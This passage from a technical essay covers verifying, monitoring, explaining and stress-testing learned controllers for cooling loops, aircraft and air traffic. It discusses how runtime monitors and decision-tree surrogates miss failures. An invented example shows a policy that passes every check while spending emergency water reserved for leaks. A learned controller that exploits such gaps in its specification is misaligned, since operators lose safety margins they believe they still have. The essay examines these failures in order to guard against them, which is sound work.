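A verifier can also be wrong. In the 2026 competition, the organisers marked one of the winning tool's answers and 94 of the fourth-placed tool's as incorrect or unsupported by a valid counterexample. A tool that reports a counterexample must supply its inputs, which anyone can check by running the network. The organisers do not yet require a checkable proof when a tool reports that no counterexample exists, but they want to eventually. A safety case that relies on such a report therefore also needs evidence that the verifier is reliable. Running a second tool helps, but less so if both tools use the same library to calculate their bounds.

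Rounding is also a problem because many verifiers model exact arithmetic, whereas a flight computer rounds every result. An output very close to a limit can fall on different sides of it on different computers. Engineers can reduce this risk by proving a slightly stricter property, for instance that the pump speed never falls below 75.1 per cent when the plant needs 75.

### From one decision to a whole flight

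All these properties concern a single run of the network. In service, each command changes the state that the network receives next. *Closed-loop* verification therefore combines the policy with a model of the machine. In *forward reachability*, engineers start with a set of possible states, bound the commands the policy could give, calculate every state those commands could lead to, and repeat from the new set.

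The invented pump policy shows how errors accumulate. Suppose the coolant warms by $0.2 \times (90 - u)$ °C per step, as in the earlier filter example. If the coolant starts anywhere between 299 and 304 °C, the policy brings it to between 301 and 304 °C after one step, and its temperature never exceeds 304 °C.

Suppose the verifier keeps only two ranges, 299 to 304 °C for the temperature and 80 to 90 per cent for the pump speed. Both ranges are exact, but the calculation must allow for coolant at 304 °C with the pump at 80 per cent, although the policy requests 80 per cent only at 300 °C or below. The upper bound on the temperature rises to 306 °C after one step and 308 °C after two. After nine steps it reaches 322 °C, which is above the loop's limit of 320 °C, so the proof fails even though the policy is safe.

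Better methods keep track of which command goes with which temperature. They still lose some of that information when the network is large or the machine's equations are nonlinear. This loss enlarges the set of possible states, and every later step starts from the larger set. Real uncertainty, such as wind, enlarges it further. If the set includes some states where ACAS Xu would advise a left turn and others where it would advise a right turn, the verifier must split the set and follow both parts. With five advisories, ten steps could produce nearly ten million sequences of advisories.

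These errors grow less in short calculations. *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey* (Xiang, Musau and colleagues, 2018) describes a design that repeats a reachability calculation while the machine runs. Each calculation takes tens of milliseconds and determines whether a complex controller may stay in charge. The machine gets a fresh measurement each time, so the errors do not accumulate over the whole mission.

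### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, started from the collisions. They defined a near collision as two aircraft within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation left, and divided all such states into small groups. For each group, their program then worked backwards:

1. It calculates where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, given the advisory that brought them there.
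2. It runs the networks on those earlier states to find out which of them would really have produced that advisory.
3. It discards the others and repeats the process from the states that remain.

If no states remain, that group is unreachable. If the program works back to a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, the distance at which the system starts to operate, it has found a possible route to a collision.

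The networks accept continuous inputs, so the program cannot run them on every earlier state. Bak and Tran rounded each state to a point on a grid, which left a finite number of cases. Their proofs apply to a system that rounds its inputs in the same way, so developers relying on a proof would have to build the rounding into the aircraft. When the program found a route to a collision, they made the grid finer until the networks also failed without rounding.

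They found such failures even though they assumed that the other aircraft flew straight at a constant speed, the sensors were perfect, and the aircraft obeyed every advisory immediately. A system that fails in these conditions cannot be safe in harder ones that include them. They did prove the rounded system safe for a narrower range of the aircraft's own speed. The result concerns an early prototype, but it shows that the earlier proofs had established little about collisions.

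### Proving that a policy stays in a safe set

Engineers can sometimes verify a policy without tracing it step by step. If every state in a set leads to a state in the same set, a proof about one step covers any number of steps. Under the pump policy, any temperature between 299 and 304 °C is followed by one between 301 and 304 °C, so the temperature never leaves the original range. Such a set resembles a recoverable set, except that the learned policy keeps the machine inside it without a backup controller.

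The 2026 competition included 12 problems of this kind, based on control tasks with two to six state variables. Each problem combined the policy, the machine's equations and the boundary of the set in one network, so an ordinary verifier could examine the whole loop. Three tools settled all 12, with six proofs and six counterexamples. A large plant has many more variables, and someone must find a suitable set before verification can begin.

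The proof also holds only if the equations describe the plant accurately. With the fouled heat exchanger from the filter example, the pump has to run at 95 per cent to hold the temperature steady, but at 304 °C the policy still outputs 90 per cent. The coolant then warms by 1 °C each step and passes 320 °C on the seventeenth, although the policy has not changed.

### Justified speculative control

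Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, address this problem by checking the model while the system runs. Engineers first write down the choices a controller may make, $\mathit{ctrl}$, and the equations of the machine, $\mathit{plant}$. They then use a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, to establish that

$$\mathit{init} \rightarrow [\{\mathit{ctrl};\, \mathit{plant}\}^*]\, \mathit{safe}.$$

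If the system starts in an allowed condition, it is safe after any number of rounds in which the controller makes a permitted choice and the machine follows the equations. The proof covers every permitted choice, so it covers a learned policy that picks among them, and nobody has to analyse the policy's network.

Software then derives two monitors from the model, together with a proof that they match it. At each step, *justified speculative control* works as follows:

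1. The model monitor tests whether the equations can explain the change from the previous state to the present one.
2. If they can, the agent chooses among the actions that the controller monitor permits.
3. If they cannot, the agent may choose any action.

Fulton and Platzer argue that the agent should be free to take other actions in the last step because, once the model is wrong, the permitted actions may no longer be safe, and restricting the agent to them could keep it from escaping danger. In simulated cruise control experiments, which they call preliminary, the agent entered fewer unsafe states when it was rewarded for returning to conditions that the model described.

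A safety plan for an aircraft or a reactor would need something more definite at that point, such as a handover to a backup controller. The backup would need its own justification, because its designers may have relied on the same equations.

The model monitor also needs accurate measurements. Fulton and Platzer assume that the agent observes the whole state directly. If the thermometer could be wrong by 1 °C, the monitor would again need five steps to distinguish a fouled cooling loop from a clean one. At 90 per cent pump speed, the coolant would be 5 °C hotter by then.

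Engineers must also describe the state by hand, which *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls a major drawback of such methods. This matters little for a cooling loop that already measures temperature and flow. A drone with a camera would first have to turn images into positions and distances, and the proof would not cover mistakes in that step. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) develops the overall approach further and derives controller monitors from a specification by a simple rewriting of its text.

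### The cost of proving the monitor's code

The software for a monitor can be faulty even if the monitor's design is correct. A programmer might use the wrong units or let an unusual reading crash the program. Engineers can prove that code is free of particular faults, but this has taken a lot of work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

Verifying software may take less work now that AI models can write machine-checked proofs. A monitor that compares a few readings with fixed limits is also much smaller than the core of an operating system, so verifying one for each aircraft or plant could become practical. But proving that the code has no memory errors would not be enough, because the monitor could still compare a coolant reading with the wrong limit.

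### Matching the proof to the safety plan

*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) describes three properties that the FAA proposed as an alternative route to approving software. *Intent* means that the specified behaviour is what people want. *Correctness* means that the system meets its specification in foreseeable conditions. *Acceptability* means that anything the specification did not require has no unacceptable effect on safety. A verifier mostly supplies evidence of correctness.

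For the pump policy, engineers would have to support several other claims before the proof could justify a command:

| Part of the proof | What engineers must still show |
|---|---|
| The speed never falls below 75 per cent | The core gets enough cooling at 75 per cent |
| The coolant is between 299 and 304 °C | Another device takes over outside that range |
| The verified network | The plant runs the same weights, with rounding too small to matter |
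| The equations for warming | They describe the real loop, including a fouled heat exchanger, or a monitor detects when they stop doing so in time |

Most of this evidence comes from ordinary engineering. The range check can be a few lines of conventional code, and a thermal analysis can establish the minimum speed. The equations are harder to support, because any mismatch between the model and the real system carries over into the proof.

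Acceptability is even harder to verify, because it concerns effects that nobody thought to specify. A proof that the hypothetical cooling controller always keeps the temperature within its limit would still hold if the controller drained the emergency tank.

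## Explaining and recording individual actions

A proof covers only what someone thought to specify, so people will still have to ask why a controller did something unexpected. Suppose the learned controller in the submarine loop cuts its heaters from eight to five. An engineer could explain the change in at least three ways, shown here with invented readings.

| Answer | Example | What it leaves open |
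|---|---|---|
| A record | Leg 1 read 333 K and leg 2 read 337 K. The controller went from eight heaters to five. | Why it chose five |
| The inputs that mattered | If leg 2 had read 334 K, the controller would have kept all eight on. | Whether five was safe |
| A safety reason | Eight heaters would have taken leg 2 past its limit of 338 K, and five could not. | Whether the prediction was right |

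People use "explanation" for all three, but only the safety reason bears directly on whether the action was acceptable. The other two help someone find or test that reason.

### Records and inputs

Rerunning a policy with the exact inputs and the right version of the weights gives the same probabilities, but it may not give the same action, because some policies draw their actions at random from those probabilities. If a policy gives eight heaters a 70 per cent chance and five heaters a 30 per cent chance, and the draw comes out as five, only the draw explains why it chose five rather than eight. In one demonstration by Montana and colleagues, the trained agent at first chose its actions this way, which is partly why the loop never settled. When they switched the agent to always taking the most probable action, the number of heaters varied less. Plant operators would want that setting too,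 or else a record of every draw.

Engineers can find out which inputs affected an action in several ways. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) applies three of them to a controller for industrial air compressors. *Perturbation* changes an input to see whether the action changes. A *sensitivity gradient* measures how quickly the output changes with each input near the current state. *SHAP* compares the output with an average output and divides the difference among the inputs.

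These methods can seem to contradict each other. The invented pump policy with two neurons runs the pump at 80 per cent up to 300 °C, raises it to 90 per cent by 302 °C and holds it there. At 303 °C both neurons are on, and the gradient is

$$\frac{du}{dx} = 5 - 5 = 0.$$

An investigator who looked only at the gradient would wrongly conclude that the temperature had no influence, even though it is the policy's only input. Changing the reading to 300 °C lowers the speed to 80 per cent. Both results are correct because the gradient measures the effect of a slight change in temperature, while the perturbation tests a larger one.

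Engineers can also check whether the sensitivities agree with physics. *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning* (2026) describes a network that learned to imitate a conventional optimising controller for a nuclear plant. When the network processed slow and fast variables separately, its sensitivities formed a much clearer pattern that was consistent with reactor physics, in which the control input directly affects the concentration of boron, a neutron absorber. Sensitivity to irrelevant readings would be a reason to distrust a controller, but a controller that responds to the right reading can still respond too little or too late.

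### The Sheffield and Rolls-Royce loop

The submarine study goes further than most in examining what a cooling policy has learned. Its simulated loop has four heaters and a single thermometer in each leg. The researchers varied the temperature limit between experiments and set it to 338 K to analyse the policy.

In the demonstration, a tilt from 0 to 35 degrees warmed leg 2, and the agent switched heaters off. It switched off more heaters after a heat-exchanger fault.

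The researchers also tested the agent with false temperature readings. During training they chose the errors to be as confusing as possible, using the fast gradient sign method. In outline, the agent receives

$$\tilde{s} = s + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_s H(s)\big),$$

where $s$ is the true state, $\tilde{s}$ is the false one and $H(s)$ measures how undecided the policy is in state $s$. Each reading moves in whichever direction makes the policy less certain. The size of the error, $\epsilon$, was 0.05 in training, which corresponds to 1 K.

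With errors of 4 K, four times the training level, the agent still kept the loop temperature below its limit once the initial transient had passed. Larger errors took the temperature over the limit. An agent trained without noise lost reward faster as the errors grew.

The type of noise also changed the policy. Maps of the action chosen at each pair of leg temperatures showed that the agent trained with random errors was more cautious and left fewer heaters on, while the agent trained with deliberately confusing errors ran closer to the limit. Montana and colleagues suggest that the confusing errors led the second agent to try a wider variety of actions, so it visited more states and had to guess less.

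It was hard to tell from the maps which action the policy would take in a particular state, so the researchers fitted the decision tree that matched up to 97 per cent of 6,000 recorded decisions. The tree applies up to 11 tests in sequence to reach an action. The policy receives seven numbers, but the tree uses only the present temperature of each leg, because rules about earlier temperatures would be hard to interpret. In one branch, once the temperature passes 337.45 K, leg 1 is cut to a single heater while all four stay on in leg 2.

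Although that rule resembles one from an engineer's manual, the fitting algorithm set its threshold at 337.45 K because that value separated the recorded actions well. The threshold is only 0.55 K below the limit, so if a thermometer reads 1 K low, the water can be past 338 K while the reading is still below the threshold. The tree would then accurately describe the policy's choice without giving any assurance that the loop is safe.

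### What the tree can justify

Montana and colleagues state that using only two inputs makes the tree "unusable to control the system". Using two inputs also limits what the tree can explain. Suppose both legs read 336 K at two different times, once while warming quickly and once while cooling. The policy can distinguish these situations and may choose different actions. The tree must produce the same output for both, so it cannot help an investigator learn why the actions differed.

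The 97 per cent is also less reassuring than it sounds. The researchers do not report where the mismatches fall. If the loop spends 95 per cent of its time well below the limit, a tree could match every decision there, get only 40 per cent right near the limit, and still score

$$0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 0.4 = 0.97.$$

The mismatches may well cluster near the limit, because that is where the policy switches between actions and where the missing inputs matter most.

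Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, developed a method called VIPER that addresses this. As *MAVIPER* (2022) explains, it gives each state $s$ a weight in the fitting of

$$V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

$V(s)$ is the total reward expected if the original policy acts from state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the total expected if action $a$ is taken first and the policy acts from then on. The difference between $V(s)$ and the lowest $Q(s,a)$ is the reward lost by taking the worst action. If the worst action lowers the expected reward by 3 points at 320 K and 30 points at 337 K, the state near the limit gets ten times the weight. VIPER also runs the tree as a controller and adds the states it reaches to the training data. Montana and colleagues cite this work, but the accuracy they report counts every mismatch equally.

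Another limit is that the tree can reproduce only the actions in its recorded data. In that data, the agent used only six of the 256 possible heater settings, and the lowest of them left four heaters on. The tree therefore cannot show whether the policy would switch off every heater in an emergency.

A reviewer also has to know which policy a tree describes. The paper's tree is captioned as belonging to the agent trained with deliberately confusing errors, but the text compares it with a map captioned as belonging to the agent trained with random errors. This is probably a writing error, but the same error in a safety case could attach an explanation to the wrong controller.

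A tree that closely matches a network on individual states can still behave differently when it runs the machine. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) fitted a tree to a network that balances a pole on a moving cart. The two agreed closely on a fixed set of states, but in operation the network pushed the cart smoothly while the tree jumped rapidly between extreme forces. A pump or valve driven that way would wear out quickly.

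A surrogate can outperform the original. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a tree earned 23 per cent more reward than the network it imitated over 100 simulated episodes. The difference in reward means that the tree behaved differently from the network, so its rules cannot fully explain the network's success. In one scenario, the tree also briefly pushed a power line above 1.2 times its limit, which the total reward did not reveal.

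Montana and colleagues conclude that their surrogate "enables policy verification", though it directly enables verification only of the tree. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, faced the same gap between tree and network with simulated drones. Their trees matched 97.9 per cent of the networks' decisions, so over a mission of 200 steps each drone's tree would disagree with its network about four times. Farooq and Iqbal calculated a collision probability of 0.3 per cent for the trees, then ran the original networks and found that the safety results differed by less than 0.6 percentage points. That is close enough to support a 1 per cent limit on collision probability, but far too imprecise to support a limit of one in ten million.

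Engineers could avoid the gap by letting the tree control the machine, so that every action has an exact path of conditions behind it. However, accurate trees tend to be large. Farooq and Iqbal's trees had about 1,800 decision points each and needed hand-designed inputs, such as the distance to the nearest target. With the drones' raw observations, the match fell to 78.2 per cent. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone can trace the rules behind one action of a deep tree, but nobody can work through the whole tree in their head. One path may be enough for a single log entry, but a reviewer who has to approve the controller needs to understand the rest of the tree too.

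The submarine tree is therefore useful for finding questions to ask about the policy, but it does not justify the policy's actions. Its most valuable result was exposing a bad action.

### Is "unreachable" a sufficient defence?

The bad action was full heating when one leg is far hotter than the other, a state that cannot occur under the modelled physics. Montana and colleagues use this impossibility as their defence, though they also suggest correcting the controller by hand or retraining it.

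Their defence is a reasonable kind of argument, because no controller behaves sensibly for every conceivable input and nuclear analysts routinely leave out faults that are rare enough. But it has to cover the real control loop, including its faults, and this controller starts operating only after something has broken.

The more serious problem is that the policy receives thermometer readings, which can disagree even if physics keeps the water in the two legs at similar temperatures. Suppose both legs are at 336 K and the only thermometer in leg 1 has an ordinary fault that makes it read 300 K. The policy then receives an input from the supposedly unreachable region, and it may respond with full heating when both legs are two degrees from the limit.

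A better defence is to make the region unreachable by design. Suppose simulations with a full set of faults never produce a difference of more than 6 K between the legs, and each thermometer can be wrong by 1 K. Readings from a healthy system then differ by at most 8 K, so a simple device can hand control to a backup whenever

$$|T_1 - T_2| > 8 \text{ K}.$$

Engineers can test this by feeding in a false reading. The device would miss two thermometers that drift together, so that fault needs a separate safeguard. But the device costs so little that a British operator would struggle to argue that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable without it.

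### Giving a safety reason

Explaining the policy shows why it preferred an action, but an auditor usually needs to know why the action was allowed and what was wrong with the alternatives. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) therefore explains the shield around the policy instead.

Their method uses a model of the system to calculate the risk of breaking a safety rule within the next $h$ steps. For an action $a$ in state $s$,

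$$\mathrm{risk}(s,a,h) = \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,\mathrm{risk}(s',h-1).$$

$P(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The risk of a state is calculated assuming that the controller takes the safest available actions from then on. The shield allows an action if the action's risk is no higher than a chosen threshold.

A state is *safe* if every action passes this test and *critical* if only some do. In a *dangerous* state no action passes, so the shield allows only the least risky. In an *unsafe* state the system has already broken the rule.

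In one example, a vehicle is at position 3 and an obstacle is at position 7. An operator wants to know why the vehicle may not keep its speed, and can ask for more detail in stages:

1. The state is critical, because the obstacle is between 3 and 10 metres away.
2. Only braking is allowed, because the distance is less than 5 metres.
3. At its present speed the vehicle would reach position 5, and from there it would hit the obstacle within two steps even if it braked.

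The last answer includes a consequence that someone can check, and a similar answer is possible for the cooling loop with a 320 °C limit. At a true temperature of 313 °C, another step of reduced pumping would bring the coolant to 315 °C, and it would gain 6 °C more before the backup took effect. The monitor blocks the command because the coolant would reach 321 °C.

Such an explanation is only as accurate as the model behind it. If a heat exchanger were fouled, the monitor would give equally clear reasons based on the wrong rate of warming. The explanation also does not show why the policy chose one permitted action over another. That matters less for a safety case, provided that every permitted action really is acceptable.

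### Seconds for an operator, months for an investigator

EASA distinguishes explanations for a system's users from those for engineers and investigators. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a teaching case, shows how much these needs can differ. It describes a hypothetical supervised trial in London airspace. A learned agent recommends turns and altitude changes, and a human controller accepts, modifies or rejects each one.

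The teaching case builds on real research by the air traffic service NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes how instructors assess AI agents using a regulator-certified course for trainee controllers. In the teaching case, the learned agent has already passed that assessment, but according to the case, the actual assessments so far have covered agents based on rules and on optimisation.

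An air traffic controller has seconds to judge a recommendation, so a contrastive explanation, which names a change that would have altered the advice, may suit the task. For example, the agent advises aircraft A to turn left because aircraft B is approaching from the right, but would advise no turn if B were five nautical miles farther away. This matches how controllers think about conflicts, and the software can test the explanation by moving B in the input and running the policy again. But reading an explanation takes attention away from the other aircraft, and the advice may make the airspace less safe if the controller has to study every explanation.

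ONR's sandbox report similarly says that users in nuclear plants need clear information about what the AI is doing, what its limits are and when they should intervene. A cooling system operator's display should also distinguish commands from their results, unlike the relief valve's indicator light at Three Mile Island.

The teaching case also considers a confidence signal, in which a sudden drop in the future reward predicted by the agent's second network could warn the controller of trouble. According to the case, however, a low estimate means less expected reward, not necessarily danger. This agent's reward combines safe separation with staying on route and avoiding excessive commands, so the estimate could fall because an aircraft has strayed from its route.

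The submarine study gives another reason for caution. The agent trained with random errors predicted penalties at temperatures well below the limit, apparently because it had explored too little for its second network to estimate them accurately. Such predictions are least reliable in unfamiliar states, where an operator would most want to use them.

An investigator has months and needs much more. If the agent recommends a needlessly sharp turn, the cause may be the weight its designers gave to staying on route, which no record of that afternoon's traffic would show. The teaching case therefore wants the developers to document:

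- why they chose the reward and its weights
- which sectors, traffic conditions and periods the training covered
- which version of the policy was running
- how it performed in its qualification tests

Being able to rerun events also helps investigators. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes a simulator in which qualified controllers can question an agent, intervene and replay what it did. An investigator can test a suspected cause by changing one aircraft at a time. But if the agent's reward reflects the wrong priorities, the agent will be consistently wrong, and explanations alone may not reveal the error.

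Explanations can also shift blame onto the person who accepts them. Adelard warns that organisations often put a person "in the loop" as a "liability sink", expected to catch errors that the AI gives them no good way to detect. A human controller who accepted a bad turn after reading a plausible explanation about aircraft B might be in that position. The record should therefore include what the display showed and how long the person had to respond.

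### Why explanation is not enough

Nuclear regulators have considered how far they can rely on an explanation. The International RegLab Project brings together regulators, operators and vendors from seven countries to work through hypothetical uses of new technology. Its first exercise concerned an AI system for finding anomalies in live sensor data. According to the OECD NEA's *AI in nuclear operations*, one purpose of the system was to justify running a plant closer to its operating limits.

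The OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* describes an exercise that concluded AI systems must be able to "show their working" with justifications that people can quantify and audit. The exercise also found that explainability alone is not enough where the safety implications are high, and that such uses still need defence in depth.

Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) adds that, according to the report, participants suggested checking AI output against fixed rules or physics models, or using AI only to supplement conventional analysis. They also proposed basing expectations for AI on what the industry knows about human decisions in control rooms.

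These conclusions carry some weight because regulators helped to reach them, but the OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project* says that the exercises do not endorse any technology. The example was also a monitoring tool, and the case for other safeguards is stronger for a controller because it acts before anyone has read its explanation.

Human decisions support the same conclusion. The operators at Three Mile Island had a clear reason for cutting the emergency injection, but explaining that reason would have helped only if someone had checked it against the state of the whole plant in time to reverse the decision.

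Some language models write out intermediate reasoning steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. In its route map for ONR, Adelard asks how far this text demonstrates the rationale for a decision, and how far it provides only traceability and transparency.

How much weight a written explanation deserves depends on whether it influenced the action. The submarine policy outputs only probabilities. If engineers added a language model to describe its decisions, each description would be written after the decision and could not have caused it. The description might save an operator time, but an auditor should give it no more weight than the data it summarises.

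If a language model writes its steps before recommending a pump speed, the text may have influenced the recommendation. Engineers can test this by changing a step, such as replacing "leg 2 is near its limit" with "leg 2 is cool", and running the model again. If the recommended speed stays the same, that step probably had little influence. Text that did influence the recommendation can still contain a false claim about the plant, so engineers also need to check the safety reason independently.

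### A log entry that leads back to the safety plan

The following invented entry is for the loop with a 320 °C limit and an emergency tank, after the policy has opened the tank's valve 28 times.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time and versions | 14 July, 15:42:10. Policy 3.2, monitor 1.4, safety plan issue 7 |
| Measurements | Coolant 312 °C, accurate to 1 °C. Tank 244 tonnes. Pumps working. No leak detected |
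| Policy's proposal | Continue reduced pumping and open the tank valve once |
| Input that mattered | At 309 °C the policy would not have proposed opening the valve |
| Temperature check | At most 313 + 2 − 2 = 313 °C after the step. Limit for recovery 314 °C. Passed |
| Tank check | 244 − 2 = 242 tonnes. Minimum 244 tonnes. Failed |
| Command applied | Valve stays shut. Backup controller restores full pumping |
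| Check on that command | At most 313 + (3 × 2) = 319 °C. Limit 320 °C. Passed |
| Safety function | Removing heat from the core |
| Requirement in the plan | Keep eight hours of emergency cooling at 30 tonnes an hour, plus 4 tonnes for the backup |
| Evidence | Cooling calculation for the reserve. Test record for the backup |
| Message to the operator | "Valve blocked: tank at reserve. Pump going to full speed." |
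| Measured result | Full pumping after three steps. Highest reading 318 °C |

In the temperature check, the coolant gains 2 °C from reduced pumping and loses 2 °C to the cold water from the tank.

An auditor can trace the shut valve to the failed check, then to the requirement, and then to the calculation that eight hours at 30 tonnes an hour needs 240 tonnes. Running version 3.2 of the policy on the same measurements should reproduce its proposal. The auditor can use the last row to check the monitor's model. The reading of 318 °C is consistent with the predicted maximum of 319 °C, while 322 °C would have suggested a fouled heat exchanger.

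The operator needs only the message. The rest is kept for later use and takes little space. At one entry every ten seconds, the plant would produce about 3.2 million entries a year, or roughly 6 gigabytes if each takes two kilobytes. Nobody will read them all, so auditors need to be able to search them by command, failed check and requirement.

Such a search would show that the policy had been using water reserved for leaks to save electricity, which this entry only suggests. The plan set aside the tank's other 60 tonnes to replace water lost through leaks, and no leak had occurred. The policy had used 56 of those tonnes and the last 4 are reserved for the backup, so the plant now has no water left for a leak, even though all 28 openings passed the temperature and tank checks. If each entry had also had to name the leak that made the opening necessary, the first opening would have failed.

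## How much confidence testing and simulation can give

A log like the cooling loop's is also test evidence. If it covers 10,000 hours and the coolant never passed its limit, that counts in the controller's favour even if nobody can explain any entry, because a controller that failed often would probably have failed by now. The strength of this evidence can be calculated, and it is too weak to show that a controller meets the very low failure rates aviation demands.

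### Counting hours without a failure

Suppose a controller fails at an average rate of $\lambda$ per hour, and what happens in one hour does not affect the next. The chance of $n$ hours without a failure is $e^{-\lambda n}$. At a high rate, a long clean run would be very lucky, so testers rule out any rate that would have given the run less than a 5 per cent chance. The highest rate they cannot rule out satisfies

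$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

This is the 95 per cent upper limit. For equipment that acts only on demand, such as a protection system, the same reasoning applies to $n$ demands without a failure. Solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives an upper limit of about $3/n$ on $p$, the probability of failure per demand.

| Claim | Failure-free evidence needed |
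|---|---|
| One unwanted reactor shutdown in 20 years | 60 years of operation |
| One failure in 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands |
| One failure in 100,000 hours (aviation's limit for a major failure) | 300,000 hours, or 34 years |
| One failure in a billion hours (the limit for a catastrophic failure) | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

A single failure during the test raises the 3 to about 4.7, so the testers need over half as much evidence again.

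Butler and Finelli made this argument about conventional programs in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A programming mistake has no failure rate of its own. It causes failures only on certain inputs, and because those inputs arrive unpredictably, the failures do too. The same is true of a policy that has stopped learning. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, Butler and Finelli calculated that testers would have to run 10,000 copies for 114 years to expect one failure.

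Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. If an observer knows nothing about a program except that it has run for $t_0$ hours without failing, the chance that it survives another $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

After 1,000 clean hours, there is an even chance of another 1,000 and only a 9 per cent chance of another 10,000.

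Regulators nevertheless approve flight software without billions of hours of testing, by relying on development assurance. Littlewood and Strigini ask how much confidence a development method can give. If it has succeeded $n$ times out of $n$, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Ten successes therefore leave a one-in-twelve chance that the next product falls short. Learning assurance has hardly any of the decades of service behind conventional flight software, so a learned controller needs more evidence from testing than conventional software does, even though testing can't provide much.

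### When the count no longer applies

Testers count only what they have defined as a failure. As Adelard points out, the lack of a specification for AI behaviour therefore limits what testing can achieve. For example, the hypothetical controller that drained its emergency tank would have passed any test that checked only for overheating.

The count also applies to only one version of the controller. When conventional software fails a test, a programmer can often repair a few lines and argue that the rest is unchanged. Littlewood and Strigini are wary even of this, because a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount, and only another long run without failures would show that it hadn't. Retraining a policy can change every weight, so a cautious reviewer would restart the count unless the developers can show that the new policy behaves like the old one.

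Repairs also bring smaller and smaller benefits, because frequent faults tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system whose developers fixed each fault as they found it. After 40 failures, the total test time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the new estimate.

A change of environment can do as much damage as a change of policy. Suppose a drone completes 10,000 flights without a failure, and 100 of them meet icing. The upper limit is 3/10,000, or 0.03 per cent per flight. But the icing flights alone support a limit of only 3/100. If the operator moves the drone to a region where one flight in five meets icing, and all of the risk lies in those flights, the limit becomes

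$$0.2 \times \frac{3}{100} = 0.6 \text{ per cent},$$

which is twenty times weaker, although neither the drone nor its record has changed.

### What a simulator can add

A simulator can easily supply the hours. A thousand copies, each running a thousand times faster than real time, would complete 3 billion simulated hours in 125 days.

Simulation can also produce events that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. Suppose a plant loses a coolant pump once in ten years. Observing 30,000 such losses in real operation would take 300,000 years, but a simulator can start every run with the pump failing. If the controller handles all 30,000, the upper limit on its failure rate is one controller failure per 10,000 pump losses, or one per 100,000 years of operation. The frequency of pump losses comes from the plant's records, so the simulator only has to be accurate about what happens after one.

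Engineers can also deliberately search for failures. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) describes a search that focuses on the corners and edges of the range of test conditions. Where two points on an edge give different results, the search tests points between them until it locates the boundary between success and failure. The researchers also ran a full grid of 1,152 trials to check the method. They acknowledge that searching only the corners could miss failures in the interior.

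A learned controller may fail an easy test after passing a hard one. Engineers often test a bridge or a pressure vessel at its worst load and infer that it will hold a lighter one. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that eight autopilots did not behave consistently enough to support that inference for driving software. Engineers can still use the worst case in the thermal analysis of a fuel rod, because the physics of heating is well understood. But a learned controller that copes with a failed pump at full power may mishandle one at half power, so testers have to try both.

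### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing trains a second agent to make the first one fail. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, let this adversary choose the disturbances in a simulation, such as gusts of wind or the movements of other aircraft. The adversary's total reward is

$$\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid s_t) + \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the system fails} \\ -d & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

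Here $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability of disturbance $x_t$ in state $s_t$, $R_E$ is a bonus for causing a failure, and $d$ is how far the run was from a failure. The $-d$ term gives a higher reward to runs that come closer to failure. The first term favors likely disturbances, which is important because an adversary without that preference can nearly always cause a crash, for example by swerving an oncoming car into the wrong lane at the last moment in a driving simulator.

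Montana and colleagues also chose false temperature readings to confuse their cooling agent, but they did so one step at a time, while adaptive stress testing searches for whole sequences of disturbances. In the invented loop with the 320 °C limit, it might show that slight fouling combined with a thermometer that reads 1 °C low is a more likely route to overheating than severe fouling alone.

Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. The FAA gave them the software only as a compiled program, so they could not see its internal state. Instead, they controlled the simulator's random-number seeds and used a tree search that spent more runs on sequences that had scored well. Of 100 encounters between two aircraft, the search found 18 that could end in a near mid-air collision, defined as coming within 500 feet horizontally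 and 100 feet vertically. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the pilot took to respond to the first advisory, so the advice to climb sent the lower aircraft towards the other.

The researchers started with encounters that were already likely to be dangerous and then used the adversary to select what happened next, so the 18 per cent is not a collision rate. In a conventional simulation of almost six million encounters, the probability of a near collision was about 1 in 5,700 with ACAS X and 1 in 4,600 with the older system it replaces. The search found no failure in the other 82 encounters, but it may have missed some.

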